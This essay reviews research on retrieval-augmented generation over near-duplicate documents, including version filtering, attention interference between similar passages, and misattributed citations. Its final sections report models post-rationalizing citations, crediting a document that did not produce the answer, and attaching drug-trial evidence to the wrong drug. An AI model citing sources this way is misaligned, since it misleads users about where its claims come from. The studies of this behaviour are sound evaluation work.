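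On the non-disclosure agreements, Reuter and colleagues observed mismatch rates above 95% in a pool of 362 documents. (Pipitone and Houir Alami count only 95 such agreements in the benchmark, so the pool probably included other documents.) The lawyers on the team suspected that standard wording caused the mismatches, since the agreements are nearly identical apart from details such as names and dates.

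A mismatch rate above 95% may be partly due to the number of chunks returned. The agreements average 10,673 characters, or about 21 chunks of 500 characters each. For an agreement of that length, a system that returns 64 chunks has to take at least 43 of them from other documents. In general, if the right document has *n* chunks and the system returns a larger number, *k*, the mismatch rate can't be lower than 1 − n/k.

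Most of those 21 chunks wouldn't help answer the Evelozcity question, because the answer is in two short passages. Once the search has found them, filling the remaining places from other agreements does little harm. The last column of the table shows the mismatch when a search finds every useful chunk and fills all its other places from the wrong documents.

| Chunks returned (*k*) | Lowest possible mismatch with 21 chunks in the right document | Mismatch if only two chunks are useful and the search finds both |
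|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% |
| 8 | 0% | 75% |
| 32 | 34% | 94% |
| 64 | 67% | 97% |

Reuter and colleagues tested values of *k*, the number of chunks retrieved, from 1 to 64 and did not say which value produced the 95% rate. With *k* at 1, that rate would mean the search returned a chunk from the wrong contract for 19 questions in 20. With *k* at 64, the search could have found everything it needed and still scored worse than 95%. The extra chunks can do harm, since a model may quote from one of them, but the rate doesn't show whether the search missed the right passage or returned it along with many chunks from other contracts.

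### Putting the document's name back

Reuter and colleagues tested a remedy called summary-augmented chunking. A language model writes one summary of about 150 characters for each document, and the software adds it to the start of every chunk from that document before computing the embeddings. A chunk from the middle of Evelozcity's agreement then begins with "Non-Disclosure Agreement between Evelozcity and Recipient", so its embedding reflects the name in the question. The method needs only one extra language model request per document.

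The summaries roughly halved the mismatch, to an average of 19.3% over seven values of *k*. A summary doesn't change how many chunks a document has, so chunk counts can't explain the improvement. For the Evelozcity question, the top result changed from ROI Corporation's heading to the correct clause. But recall, the share of the relevant text that the search found, still averaged only 41.8%, so the model didn't receive most of the text it needed.

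Chunk size made a large difference. With chunks of 800 characters instead of 500, the mismatch after adding the same short summary was 35.0%, and doubling the summary's length lowered it to 29.7%. Chunk size may matter partly because longer chunks dilute the summary. A 150-character summary makes up nearly a quarter of the text when the chunk has 500 characters, but only about a sixth when it has 800. Longer chunks also mean fewer chunks per document, which raises the lowest possible mismatch.

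The researchers also tried adding keyword search, which favors exact word matches and so should help with names. Giving it three quarters of the weight helped to find the right contract, lowering the mismatch from 19.3% to 18.2%, but made it harder to find the right clause within the contract, lowering recall from 41.8% to 36.6%.

Two legal scholars then helped write instructions for the model to summarize what sets one agreement apart from others of its type, such as the parties, the definition of confidential information, the duration and the governing law. For the Evelozcity agreement, the model wrote "NDA between Evelozcity and Recipient; covers vehicle prototypes", followed by the obligations, the exclusions, the five-year term and California law. A lawyer would find this more useful than the generic summary. But on average the new summaries did not improve precision (the share of the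 retrieved text that was relevant) or recall, and in the Evelozcity example the result was worse. The search found the right agreement but returned its opening paragraph instead of the clause on independent development.

Reuter and colleagues offer two explanations but tested neither. First, a summary full of specific details may match fewer questions than a general one. Second, a small embedding model has to compress the summary and the chunk into a single list of numbers, so a summary dense with legal terms may outweigh the clause that follows it. The example fits the second explanation better, since the search using the lawyers' summary found the right document but chose the wrong passage.

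Neither result shows that generic summaries can separate close near-duplicates. When Pipitone and Houir Alami built the benchmark, they compared the descriptions of all the documents and removed pairs that they couldn't clearly tell apart. The remaining agreements mostly differ by company, and every question includes the company's name. Two drafts of one bill would probably get almost the same 150-character summary, because the model summarizes each document without seeing the others and so can't pick out the details that distinguish it. The lawyers' approach of listing dates and terms might work better for such drafts, but nobody has tested it on versions of the same document.

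A label can also come from the document's structure. Singh and colleagues start each passage with its position in the document, as in "GDPR > Chapter II > Article 6" for the European Union's data protection law. This doesn't require a language model, and it would distinguish the two Thai provisions on late payment. On LegalBench-RAG, the first eight chunks retrieved contained 48.2% of the relevant text, compared with 23.6% for the best alternative they tested. They also kept sections whole, added text from provisions that a section refers to, and used keyword search, so it is unclear how much the label contributed. Unless the label includes a date, it will be the same for every version of Article 6.

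### Searching by version

Unlike contracts from different companies, versions of a document share the same name. Huwiler and colleagues built VersionRAG to address this case. They argue that a version number should be a condition that a chunk must meet, not one more influence on its similarity score. To apply such a condition with a metadata filter, the software stores labels such as document and version alongside each chunk and searches only the chunks whose labels match the request.

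VersionRAG prepares a collection in four steps:

1. It reads each file's title and version from the file name or header, or has a language model extract them from the opening text.
2. It groups the versions of each document and puts them in order.
3. It splits the files into chunks and stores each chunk with its document and version.
4. It records what changed between consecutive versions. Some projects publish changelogs, which are lists of changes for each release. For the rest, the software compares the two texts line by line, and a language model describes the differences.

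A language model first classifies each question as being about what a document contains, which versions exist, or what changed. A question about the dim_feedforward setting in PyTorch 2.5 is about a document's contents, so the search is limited to chunks labeled 2.5. Six other versions list the same settings in the same surrounding text, and without this filter they could also end up in the model's context.

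Answering questions about changes requires separate records because some facts appear in no document. Huwiler and colleagues give the example of TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's software for running language models. Every version of its manual from 1.2.0rc6 onward describes a feature called NVFP4 KV Cache, and version 1.2.0rc5 doesn't mention it. The feature therefore arrived in 1.2.0rc6, but this isn't written on any page. A chunk from the 1.2.0rc6 manual shows that the feature existed by then, but not whether it existed earlier. Even a perfect search over the chunks couldn't return the answer, because finding it requires comparing two versions of the manual.

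VersionRAG answers questions about software changes by searching its change records. One example is the question of when the programming language Go gained a method called Map.Clear. VersionRAG compared the manuals for Go 1.22.0 and 1.23.0, found 193 differences, and recorded the new method as a change between those two versions. When a version of the system without change records got such questions wrong, it stated a wrong answer confidently about 88% of the time instead of admitting that it didn't know. In one case it named version 3.7 when the correct answer was 3.13.

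The researchers built two datasets to test this. VersionQA-Software has 869 questions on 882 versions of software manuals and changelogs, including those for Python, Node.js and PyTorch. VersionQA-Legal has 547 questions on 355 dated versions of text from five amended British laws, among them the Equality Act 2010 and the Data Protection Act 2018. A language model wrote the questions and answers. Two people checked a sample of 120 answers and found two wrong and two partly correct.

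Some consecutive versions of the legal texts are nearly identical. Part 1 of Schedule 4 to the Localism Act 2011 runs to about 105,000 characters, and the only difference in enacted text between its November 2012 and May 2022 versions is one subparagraph, which a later law removed. In the typical pair of consecutive versions, about a fifth of the lines differ. But 12 of the 259 pairs have identical enacted text and differ only in editors' notes on when it applied, so a quotation from that text could have come from either version.

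The table gives the range of accuracy over four language models.

| System | Software | British laws |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 34.3–57.6% | 20.7–26.0% |
| VersionRAG without change records | 78.8–87.4% | 64.5–70.4% |
| VersionRAG | 84.2–94.4% | 67.6–74.8% |

For software, indexing by version raised accuracy by 21 to 47 points, depending on the model. Adding change records raised it by another 5 to 8 points overall. Nearly all of that second gain came from questions about changes. Accuracy on those questions rose by 12 to 15 points when a changelog stated the change and by 21 to 36 points when no document did.

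The gain of 21 to 47 points overstates how often version confusion causes wrong answers to ordinary questions. A third of the software questions ask which versions exist or when an unannounced change happened, and standard RAG has almost no way to answer those. VersionRAG also shows the language model the document and version of each chunk, while the standard system kept no such labels, so some of the gain may come from the labels rather than from better search. The researchers graded answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about citations.

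Huwiler and colleagues also compared VersionRAG with a plain metadata filter to test whether it needs its graph, a network of linked records for documents, versions and changes. The filter used the same program to identify the document and version a question was about, then searched only the chunks with those labels. It answered 85.5% of the software questions correctly, compared with 86.1% for the graph without change records, a difference small enough to be chance. The full system reached 94.4%. They ran this comparison with only one language model, but it suggests that a developer who needs the right version of a text, and not a history of its changes, can get most of the benefit by labeling chunks in an ordinary database.

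### Why dates don't put versions in order

Sorting documents by date and using the latest one, or the latest before a given day, fails for software because developers maintain several versions at once. Python 3.8.10 and 3.9.5 came out on the same day. The documentation for 3.6.15 is more recent than that for 3.8.10, so someone who chose the newer of those two pages would get the manual for the older version.

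Huwiler and colleagues compared VersionRAG with other systems, including TG-RAG, which organizes facts along a timeline. TG-RAG answered between 34.0% and 52.1% of the software questions correctly, sometimes better and sometimes worse than standard RAG. Its index contained 732 entries for dates and only 5 for versions, because the program that reads dates rejected version numbers. This can't fully explain its low scores, because it answered only 13.2% to 32.2% of the questions about British laws correctly, even though the versions of those laws have dates that it could read.

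VersionRAG also simplifies the problem by putting all the versions of a document in a single line, whereas real projects branch. When developers add a security fix to an old release after a newer one has come out, "the previous version" can mean two things, and a feature may first appear in a different version on each branch. The researchers did not test branching histories. The system also cannot answer a question about what a project added in the third quarter of 2023, because that requires matching dates to releases.

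Missing versions cause a less obvious error. Huwiler and colleagues removed intermediate versions from the collection and asked the system again when certain changes had happened. With only 26% of the versions left, it named the correct version for 19.6% of the questions, down from 82.2%. It still found the right gap between the remaining versions in 85.0% of cases, so they conclude that the system lost precision, not correctness. That conclusion is fair if the answer gives both ends of the gap, but a reader who learns only that a feature "was added in" the later version will credit it to the wrong release.

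### When a question needs several passages

Near-duplicates hurt search more when an answer depends on several facts. *RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) describes a method for building search tests from collections of similar documents. Answering each question requires one to four separate facts, which the researchers call hops. The resulting benchmark, RedQA, covers annual reports from six technology companies, fifty American patents, parts of the United States Code and, for comparison, general Wikipedia articles. A search succeeds only if the first ten chunks it returns contain every required fact.

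The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest embedding models in the test. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between pairs of chunks, and repetition is the share of facts that also appear in another chunk.

| Texts | Similarity | Repetition | Success with one fact | Success with four facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.8% | 1.4% | 100% | 66.4% |
| Patents | 29.0% | 49.7% | 94.5% | 27.9% |
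| Company reports | 35.1% | 63.2% | 90.1% | 8.5% |
| United States Code | 40.7% | 25.1% | 85.7% | 5.0% |

The drop is too large to be explained only by four facts being harder to find than one. If the search found each of four facts in the United States Code as reliably as it finds one, and independently of the others, it would find all four about 54% of the time (0.857⁴), but it did so only 5.0% of the time. One reason is that a single question embedding has to be close to four different passages, which also lowers the success rate on Wikipedia. Cho and Lee attribute the sharper fall in the other collections to near-duplicate chunks, which take up several of the ten places and push out the remaining facts. Removing duplicates would free some of those places.

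Search scores were more closely related to how similar the chunks were than to how often facts were repeated. The United States Code has the most similar chunks and the lowest scores, although it repeats far fewer facts than the company reports do. Cho and Lee suggest that similar passages make the right one harder to find, while repeated facts give the search more than one way to succeed. This is only a reasonable guess, because the study compared four collections, which also differ in vocabulary and in how the documents are organized.

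RedQA counts any chunk that states the required fact as correct, whichever document it comes from. This is a fair way to test search, but the scores don't measure whether the search returned the right source. If a fact appears in both the 2023 and the 2024 report, the repetition makes it easier to find but harder to attribute to the right year.

### What a filter can't fix

A metadata filter works only if the question names a document or version. When it doesn't, VersionRAG searches all the versions together, as standard RAG would. The developer could make the latest version the default, which would suit a programmer with up-to-date software but not a historian, or a lawyer whose case depends on the law as it stood in 2012. Some questions in VersionRAG's test data also name no version. Huwiler and colleagues took the answer to each from a single version without checking whether it held for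 the others, and their audit found one answer that was correct for only one version.

The system also has to determine why a question mentions a version. It can answer "What does this setting do in version 2.5?" by searching only the documents for 2.5, but "Was this setting added in version 2.5?" needs a wider search, because those documents alone can't show what was missing from 2.4. VersionRAG classified most kinds of question correctly at least 96.5% of the time. The rate fell to between 70.5% and 77.9% for questions about changes listed in a changelog, because these often name a version and so look like requests for that version's content.

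Wrong labels are more dangerous when the search filters by them. In a standard search, a mislabeled chunk can still rank highly because of its text. A strict filter removes it, and the model receives either nothing or the wrong text labeled as right. The labels in VersionRAG's tests were mostly reliable because the files give their versions in a regular format. When a language model extracted the labels instead, accuracy was 86.9%, compared with 87.6%. But these were well-kept manuals, and both wrong answers in the audit came from putting versions in the wrong order. In one case, a release candidate, a trial version that precedes a release, was placed after the release itself.

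A person or program also has to decide which documents are versions of each other. *GVD* (2026), a system for managing collections of guidelines, first looks for stored documents whose average rule embedding is similar to the new document's. It then compares the rules one by one and treats the new document as a version of an old one only if enough of each document's rules match rules in the other. Requiring matches in both directions keeps the system from treating a short document as a version of a longer one just because it repeats part of it.

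Any such test needs a threshold, and near-duplicates fall just above or below it. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, and SB 53, which became law, share definitions and the plan for a public computing cluster. With a loose threshold, the test could label SB 53 as a new version of SB 1047, while a strict threshold could lead it to label a heavily amended draft of SB 53 as an unrelated bill. Either mistake would put the wrong label on every chunk of the document.

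Filtering by an accurate label can still exclude a relevant document. The Future of Life Institute's press release on the *Statement on Superintelligence* is dated March 2026, so a filter for October 2025, when the statement came out, would exclude it.

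## How similar passages interfere once the model is reading them

Even when search returns the right passage, as it did in the Node.js case, a model can take its answer from the one beside it. A model looks up details across the whole context at once, rather than first picking a document and then reading it, and passages that match the same question interfere with each other.

### Looking up a detail by its cue

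A model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Attention is the operation that brings information from earlier tokens to the point where the model is writing. There the model computes a query, a list of numbers representing what to look for. Each earlier token has a label, which is also a list of numbers, and some content. The better a label matches the query, the higher the token's score, and a formula turns the scores into weights:

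aⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(s₁) + … + exp(sₙ))

Here sⱼ is the score of token j, aⱼ is its weight, and n is the number of tokens. The model adds up the content of all the tokens in proportion to their weights. It does this in many units called attention heads, spread over a series of layers.

The weights always add up to 1, so tokens that match the same cue split the weight between them. Suppose a user asks for the maximum fine under SB 53, and the context contains the signed law and some earlier drafts with a different figure. The cue "maximum fine" matches all of them. Suppose also that the signed law scores 2, each draft scores 1, and nothing else in the context gets any weight. With one draft present, the law gets 73% of the weight. With three drafts it gets 48%, and with ten it gets 21%, even though it still scores higher than each draft.

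Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, work this out for a simplified model with one layer, in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention on it. The odds of the current value against all *k* old ones together are

exp(s_c/T) / (exp(s₁/T) + … + exp(s_k/T))

where s_c is the current value's score and T is a constant that sets how strongly high scores dominate. Each additional old value lowers the odds, even though the current value's own score hasn't changed.

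The value closer to the question doesn't always get the higher score. Many models represent distance by rotating the lists of numbers they use to compute these scores. In the simplified model, the nearer value's score minus the farther value's is a weighted sum of sine waves, which can be negative. Real models have many layers that can correct for this, so the derivation shows how the error can arise but not how often it does.

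### Keeping a fact with its owner

To answer a question about one of several things, a model also needs a record of which detail belongs to which thing. Researchers call this binding. An early account came from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, who proposed three steps:

1. For each pair of an entity and an attribute, such as a country and its capital, the model creates an internal tag.
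2. It stores that tag with both the entity and the attribute.
3. When a question names the entity, the model retrieves the attribute with the same tag.

The tag seems to depend heavily on order. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), Dai, Heinzerling and Inui found the part of a model's internal state that encodes whether an entity and its attribute came first, second or third. When they altered it, the model gave the entity another entity's attribute.

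Order works well for two or three pairs but poorly for twenty, as Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, found. They ran a model on two texts and copied part of its internal state from one run into the other. The first text was "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. In the second text Joe loved ale, Ann loved pie and Pete loved jam, and the question was about Ann. The answer to the first question after the swap shows what the copied state contained:

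- "Jam" means it contained a position. Ann came second in the second text, and the second person in the first text is Joe, who loves jam. This is the positional mechanism.
- "Ale" means it contained the name Ann, which the model then looked up in the first text. This is the lexical mechanism.
- "Pie" means it contained a direct pointer to the word "pie", the answer in the second text. This is the reflexive mechanism.

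Models used all three mechanisms. In lists of twenty groups, position decided the answer for the first and last groups. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behavior, and many of the other answers came from nearby groups. A simulation combining all three mechanisms reached 95% similarity to the model's output probabilities. A simulation using position alone reached 44%, below the 50% reached by treating every answer as equally likely.

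Every name in these lists was different, but near-duplicate sources repeat the same names. The function assert.CallTracker appears in the passages from all three versions of the Node.js manual, so a lookup by name matches all three. The version number would distinguish them, but it may be hundreds of tokens away or missing from the chunk. The model would then have to rely mostly on position, which tends to make it pick a neighboring passage by mistake, and neighbors in a list of search results are often the other versions. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not test repeated names, so this is an inference from their results.

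Distance between the groups adds to the difficulty. The researchers put neutral filler sentences between the groups, up to 500 tokens at a time, and tested a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The lexical mechanism weakened as they added more filler. With 10,000 tokens of filler, the positional signal had almost vanished for every group in the first half of the list except the first.

### Recalling the latest of many values

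Psychologists distinguish two kinds of interference between memories. In proactive interference, older information makes newer information harder to recall, and retroactive interference is the opposite. A model shows something like proactive interference when it reports the penalty in a draft of a law as the penalty in the signed version, and something like retroactive interference when it attributes the final text's wording to the first draft.

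In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) adapted a standard psychological test of proactive interference for language models. The model reads a stream of key-value pairs, then has to give the latest value for each key. In a short example, the key "visual art" gets the values Braque, Pollock, Basquiat and seascape in turn, mixed with values for other keys, so the correct answer is seascape. The full test had 46 keys with 3 to 400 values each. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, so it dropped about as much from 10 to 20 values as from 100 to 200.

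Instructions to the model barely helped. Telling it partway through to forget all earlier values of a key raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 values per key, and errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Wang and Sun had more success inserting a made-up question and answer before the last 120 updates, as if an earlier task had just ended. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values per key as it had with 30 to 45.

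Longer values made the task harder. With 20 values per key, lengthening each one from one word to ten lowered every model's accuracy to below 40%. Quotations are often longer than ten words, but they are probably easier to copy than these values, which were unrelated words run together, as in "AppleOrangeBanana".

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) gave 39 models the same streams and asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per key, average accuracy was 94% on both tasks. With 300, it was 25% for the first value and 3% for the latest. Every model did better on the first value, whereas people usually find the latest easier in comparable tests.

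The models seldom invented their wrong answers. When the question was about the latest value, 56.1% of errors gave an earlier value of the same key, 42.5% gave no value, and 0.2% gave a value that appeared nowhere in the stream. These shares include errors from 15 more models that completed only part of the test. More than 97% of wrong answers contained no sign of doubt, though this figure seems to combine both tasks.

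Models differed enormously. The table shows a score that summarizes accuracy from 3 to 300 values, with a maximum of about 188.

| Model | First value | Latest value |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 178.4 | 170.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 162.5 | 123.6 |
| GPT-5 | 186.4 | 99.2 |
| o3 | 185.8 | 76.0 |
| o1 | 186.4 | 22.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 126.1 | 1.0 |

The score gives each tenfold increase in values equal weight, so about three quarters of it comes from streams with at most 100 values per key. That is why Claude Opus 4.5 can score 170.3 even though average accuracy at 300 values was 3%. Some scores also look unreliable. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for first values, but the paper lists their accuracy at 300 values as 38% and 100%, respectively.

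A model's size predicted how well it recalled first values but not latest ones. Step-by-step reasoning did not reliably help with the latest value either, since o1, a reasoning model, ranked 35th of 39.

Newer results are better, at least for simple questions. Guo and colleagues asked models for the current value of a single variable after showing them 256 old values. GPT-4o returned an old value on 32 of 36 prompts, but GPT-5 and a Gemini model got all 36 right. GPT-5's middling score in the March study may therefore come partly from reporting 46 values in each session. In an experiment that supports this explanation, Wang and Sun kept the text the same length and changed only the number of keys they asked about. Llama 4 Maverick was almost perfect with two keys and scored below 5% with 46. Someone asking about one bill is closer to the two-key case, so the drop to 3% overstates the risk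 for an ordinary question.

### When the model has the right value and gives the old one

A model that answers wrongly may have lost track of the current value, or it may still have that value but select another. Guo and colleagues tested these two explanations with their benchmark, CICM, in which a user changes preferences about meals, music or learning over a long conversation.

They first ruled out length as the main cause. On a simpler task with the same structure, Qwen2.5-7B stayed nearly perfect on long texts without competing values, but got worse as old values were added and the length stayed the same. Of its 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable and none were invented.

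Next, they trained a linear probe, a simple program that predicts a fact from a model's internal numbers. On conversations where the model had answered with an old preference, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen and 82.2% for Llama. When they shuffled the labels as a control, the figure was between 3.2% and 6.4%. The current preference was therefore still available inside the model. In Qwen, the share of attention on old preferences was also 19 points higher on failures than on correct answers.

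To test whether attention caused the errors, the researchers changed it directly. In the very small Pythia-160M, removing the attention heads that favored old values corrected 38.4% of the answers that gave an old value in a new set of examples, compared with 8.7% when randomly chosen heads were removed. In larger models, the researchers raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of the old ones. This increased accuracy from 5% to 81% for Mistral-7B and from 42% to 89% for Llama-3.1-8B, but a simpler, fixed adjustment barely changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-14B. The adjustment relied on a program that had already identified the correct value, so the results are better evidence that attention is a cause of the errors than that adjusting it is a practical remedy.

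Mentioning an old value again can lead a model to answer with it. When the researchers moved a sentence that explicitly called a preference out of date closer to the question, Qwen2.5-7B's rate of old-value answers rose from 14.8% to 36.7%. GPT-4o made no such errors in either position. Documents often mention an old value while explaining that it changed. The committee's analysis of SB 53, for example, mentions the old $10 million penalty when it explains the amendment that cut it. If Qwen's behavior carries over to documents, adding an accurate account of the change could make a weaker model more likely to report the old figure.

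More capable models also fail when the history is harder. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations and asked for the final state of one item. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, though nine of Claude's other responses were cut off by the length limit. Both models got all 40 right when given a summary of the final state. The difficulty here is working out the current state step by step rather than choosing between two passages. Working out the current law from an old statute and its amending acts takes the same kind of work, which a model can skip if it reads a consolidated text.

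The studies disagree about which old value a model is likely to give. Guo and colleagues mostly saw recent ones. Chattaraj and Raj found that with three values per key, models that got the latest value wrong tended to give one from nearer the start of the stream. Wang and Sun saw errors shift from recent values to the earliest ones as the number of values grew, and models invented more values at the highest loads. The tasks and models differed, so there is no general rule for predicting whether a confused model will name the previous version of a document or the first.

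### From lists to letters and statutes

A list of key–value pairs resembles successive versions of a statute because the same cue leads to several answers, and only one is right. But the list is an extreme case. A search may return three or ten versions of a text but rarely 300. Documents also have titles, dates and version numbers that a question can mention, while only order separates the values in a list. This should make documents easier to tell apart, provided the chunks that the model reads include those details.

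Documents are also harder because a long stretch of text can separate a title from the relevant sentence. Medical records present both difficulties, since a patient's successive discharge summaries are dated and repeat much of the same history. *EHRNote-ChatQA* (2026), a benchmark built on such records, includes wrong answers that assign a correct clinical fact to the wrong hospital admission.

The list experiments are direct evidence that models confuse competing values in their context, but only indirect evidence about attribution, because none of them required the model to name a source.

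In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) tested models on whole documents, using 270 questions about 85 long ones. They gave each model the right document alone, with two or four others on a similar topic, or with two or four unrelated ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Documents in the context | GPT-5 mini | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document only | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
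| Plus two unrelated | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| Plus two similar | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| Plus four unrelated | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| Plus four similar | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Similar documents hurt GPT-5 mini's performance by 3 to 4 points more than unrelated ones did, a difference that was statistically significant with both context sizes pooled. Gemini showed no consistent effect, and Grok's performance dropped mainly with four similar documents. Even GPT-5 mini's result is a little uncertain, because the similar documents contained somewhat more text than the unrelated ones.

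MUDDLE can't show how near-duplicates affect models, because Luo and colleagues deliberately excluded them. They rejected any document that contained the answer or had a Jaccard overlap of 0.45 or more with the right document, meaning that the words found in both made up at least 45% of the words found in either. Two consecutive versions of the PyTorch manual would almost certainly exceed that limit. The scores also count "Not answerable" as wrong, so some of the drop could come from models declining to answer rather than answering from the wrong document.

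A closer test would add documents that correctly answer a slightly different question. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) does this for search agents. It changes one condition in a question, finds the new answer, and adds true documents about that answer to the collection. An agent that then gives the new answer to the original question has misapplied a true source. For bills, the changed condition could be the year or the bill number.

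### When the copies agree

If similar passages compete for attention, several copies of the same document might also make a model's answers less accurate. Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026), in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, tested this with four small models and 1,900 questions about fictional events, which the models couldn't have learned about in training. They gave each model up to five exact copies of a document, five paraphrases, or five independently written documents that supported the same answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

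| Documents in the context | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 53.2 | 69.6 | 72.6 | 68.9 |
| Five exact copies | 52.5 | 66.3 | 72.1 | 68.2 |
| Five paraphrases | 56.7 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 67.7 |
| Five independent documents | 77.2 | 86.9 | 87.8 | 80.1 |

Copies and paraphrases changed scores by at most a few points, up or down. This is compatible with the interference results because the copies never contradicted each other. When five passages all contain the same answer, the model reads that answer however it divides its attention among them. In the list experiments, the old values differed from the current one, so any attention they received pulled the answer away from the current value.

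When copies of a passage agree, a model can get the facts right from any of them, but their agreement doesn't help it choose which one to cite. Ross and colleagues cite an experiment by Jain and Vedam (2026) in which duplicating a retrieved passage changed which passage the model credited but not how accurate its answers were. The same problem arises with the Texas Tribune's syndicated articles.

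Repetition matters more when sources conflict. Ross and colleagues report that Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that repeating a single source word for word swayed models as strongly as a majority of separate sources. If five websites reprint the penalty from an early draft of a law and only one page has the final version, the reprints could influence the model more, even though they add no independent evidence.

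Near-duplicate sources share some passages and differ in others. When a model draws on a shared passage, it is likely to get the content right but may credit the wrong document. Confusing the passages that differ can make the content wrong as well. A test that scores only answers will miss correct content credited to the wrong document, so a good score is weak evidence that the model can tell the documents apart.

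### Evidence about the wrong drug

Suppose a doctor asks how well drug X works against a disease. The model cites a real clinical trial and reports its results accurately, but the trial tested drug Y. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim, 2026) studies this error in medical RAG systems. The usual automatic checks miss it because the results appear in the cited document. An entailment check would catch the error only if the claim named the drug, just as it would catch the Node.js error only if the claim included the version number.

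Across 13 models, the rate of deceptive grounding ranged from 8% to 87% under the conditions most likely to provoke it. Extra training on medical text did not prevent the error, and models with such training reached 86.7%. In a deployed system, the researchers examined 740 drug-disease pairs and found the error in 7.8% of cases. The deployed figure is a better guide to ordinary use, while the range across models shows how much the choice of model can matter when the documents are misleading.

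The rate in the deployed system rose to 13.6% for recently approved drugs, probably because there are fewer studies of new drugs, so a search returns more about older, related ones. The same problem could affect questions about the latest version of a law or manual if the collection mostly covers earlier versions.

Caruzzo and colleagues also removed drug-specific clinical evidence from the retrieved documents. The models then stopped crediting one drug's results to another, but in every remaining failure they made something up. Removing the misleading passages therefore changed the kind of error, but the models still didn't reliably admit that they lacked evidence. Anyone who filters out the wrong versions of a document should also check that the right version contains an answer.

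As a remedy, they propose an entity check, which tests whether the cited evidence is about the drug in the question. Of the answers it flagged, 97.0% contained the error (its precision), and it caught 98.7% of all the errors (its recall). If both rates held for 1,000 answers with an error rate of 7.8%, the check would catch 77 of the 78 errors and wrongly flag two or three good answers. Precision usually falls as errors become rarer, so in a more accurate system a larger share of the flags would probably be false alarms.

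The study covers drugs with different names, and its documents need not be near-duplicates. It is direct evidence that models attach information to the wrong subject, but only indirect evidence that they confuse versions of one text. The check should be fairly easy to apply to SB 1047 and SB 53, because each has its own bill number. Two versions of the Localism Act share a name, so the check would also have to compare dates or version numbers.

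## How a model chooses which document to cite

Similar passages can interfere with each other and lead a model to a wrong answer. Even when the model answers correctly, it still has to choose which document to cite, and that choice may not depend on where the answer came from.

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, scored answering and citing separately. In their example, a model has to say when a coup took place in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A model can give the right date but cite only one of these documents, which leaves the reader unable to confirm the answer. Buchmann and Gurevych gave each model about 20 documents per question and scored citations only when the model had answered correctly. When a single document held the answer, every model with more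 than 3 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model) cited it at least 95% of the time. When the answer depended on two to four documents, GPT-5.2 cited 87% of the necessary documents and Llama 3.1 8B cited 54%.

Most models can find the right document when only one fits. With near-duplicates, several documents may fit, so which one the model cites depends on how it attaches citations.

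### Citing after the fact

Some systems write the answer first and then search for a document to support it. Wallat and colleagues point out that these citations are unfaithful by design, because the document played no part in producing the answer. A model that writes its citations along with the answer may cite faithfully, but it can also post-rationalize, choosing a passage to fit an answer it recalled from training. The match may be shallow. For example, a model answering a question about Berlin could cite a document about the city's nightlife just because it contains the word "Berlin".

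Wallat and colleagues suggest two conditions that a faithful citation should meet. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited document, the model should change its answer or reach it another way. If someone adds irrelevant material to the context, the citation should stay where it was. They tested the condition about irrelevant material on Command R+, a model that its developer, Cohere, trained to answer with citations:

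1. The model answered a question from five retrieved passages and cited them.
2. The researchers copied a short cited phrase from the answer and added it to the end of another passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that phrase.

The model repeated the phrase in 63–70% of the new answers. In those answers, it cited the altered passage 12% of the time when that passage was chosen at random, 57% when the model had considered it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

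*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. In one case the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. Khan and Bhuyan then added the words "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in its context.

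When Khan and Bhuyan planted four words in a passage that the search had returned but the model had not cited, the citation moved to that passage for 9–15% of claims on three sets of questions about Wikipedia articles, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. Wallat and colleagues found a rate of 57% for such passages. The two studies used different models and chose their phrases differently, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every claim, including those where the new answer did not repeat the planted phrase.

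Khan and Bhuyan also compared each result with the model's citations when nothing had been planted. This comparison matters most for passages that the model had already cited for another sentence. When any citation to such a passage counted, the model cited these passages 79–90% of the time with the planted words. It cited them 100% of the time without the planted words, because the researchers had chosen passages that the model cited. When they counted only citations attached to the planted claim, the rate was 11–20%. Wallat and colleagues made no such comparison, so their 55% could include citations that the planted phrase did not cause.

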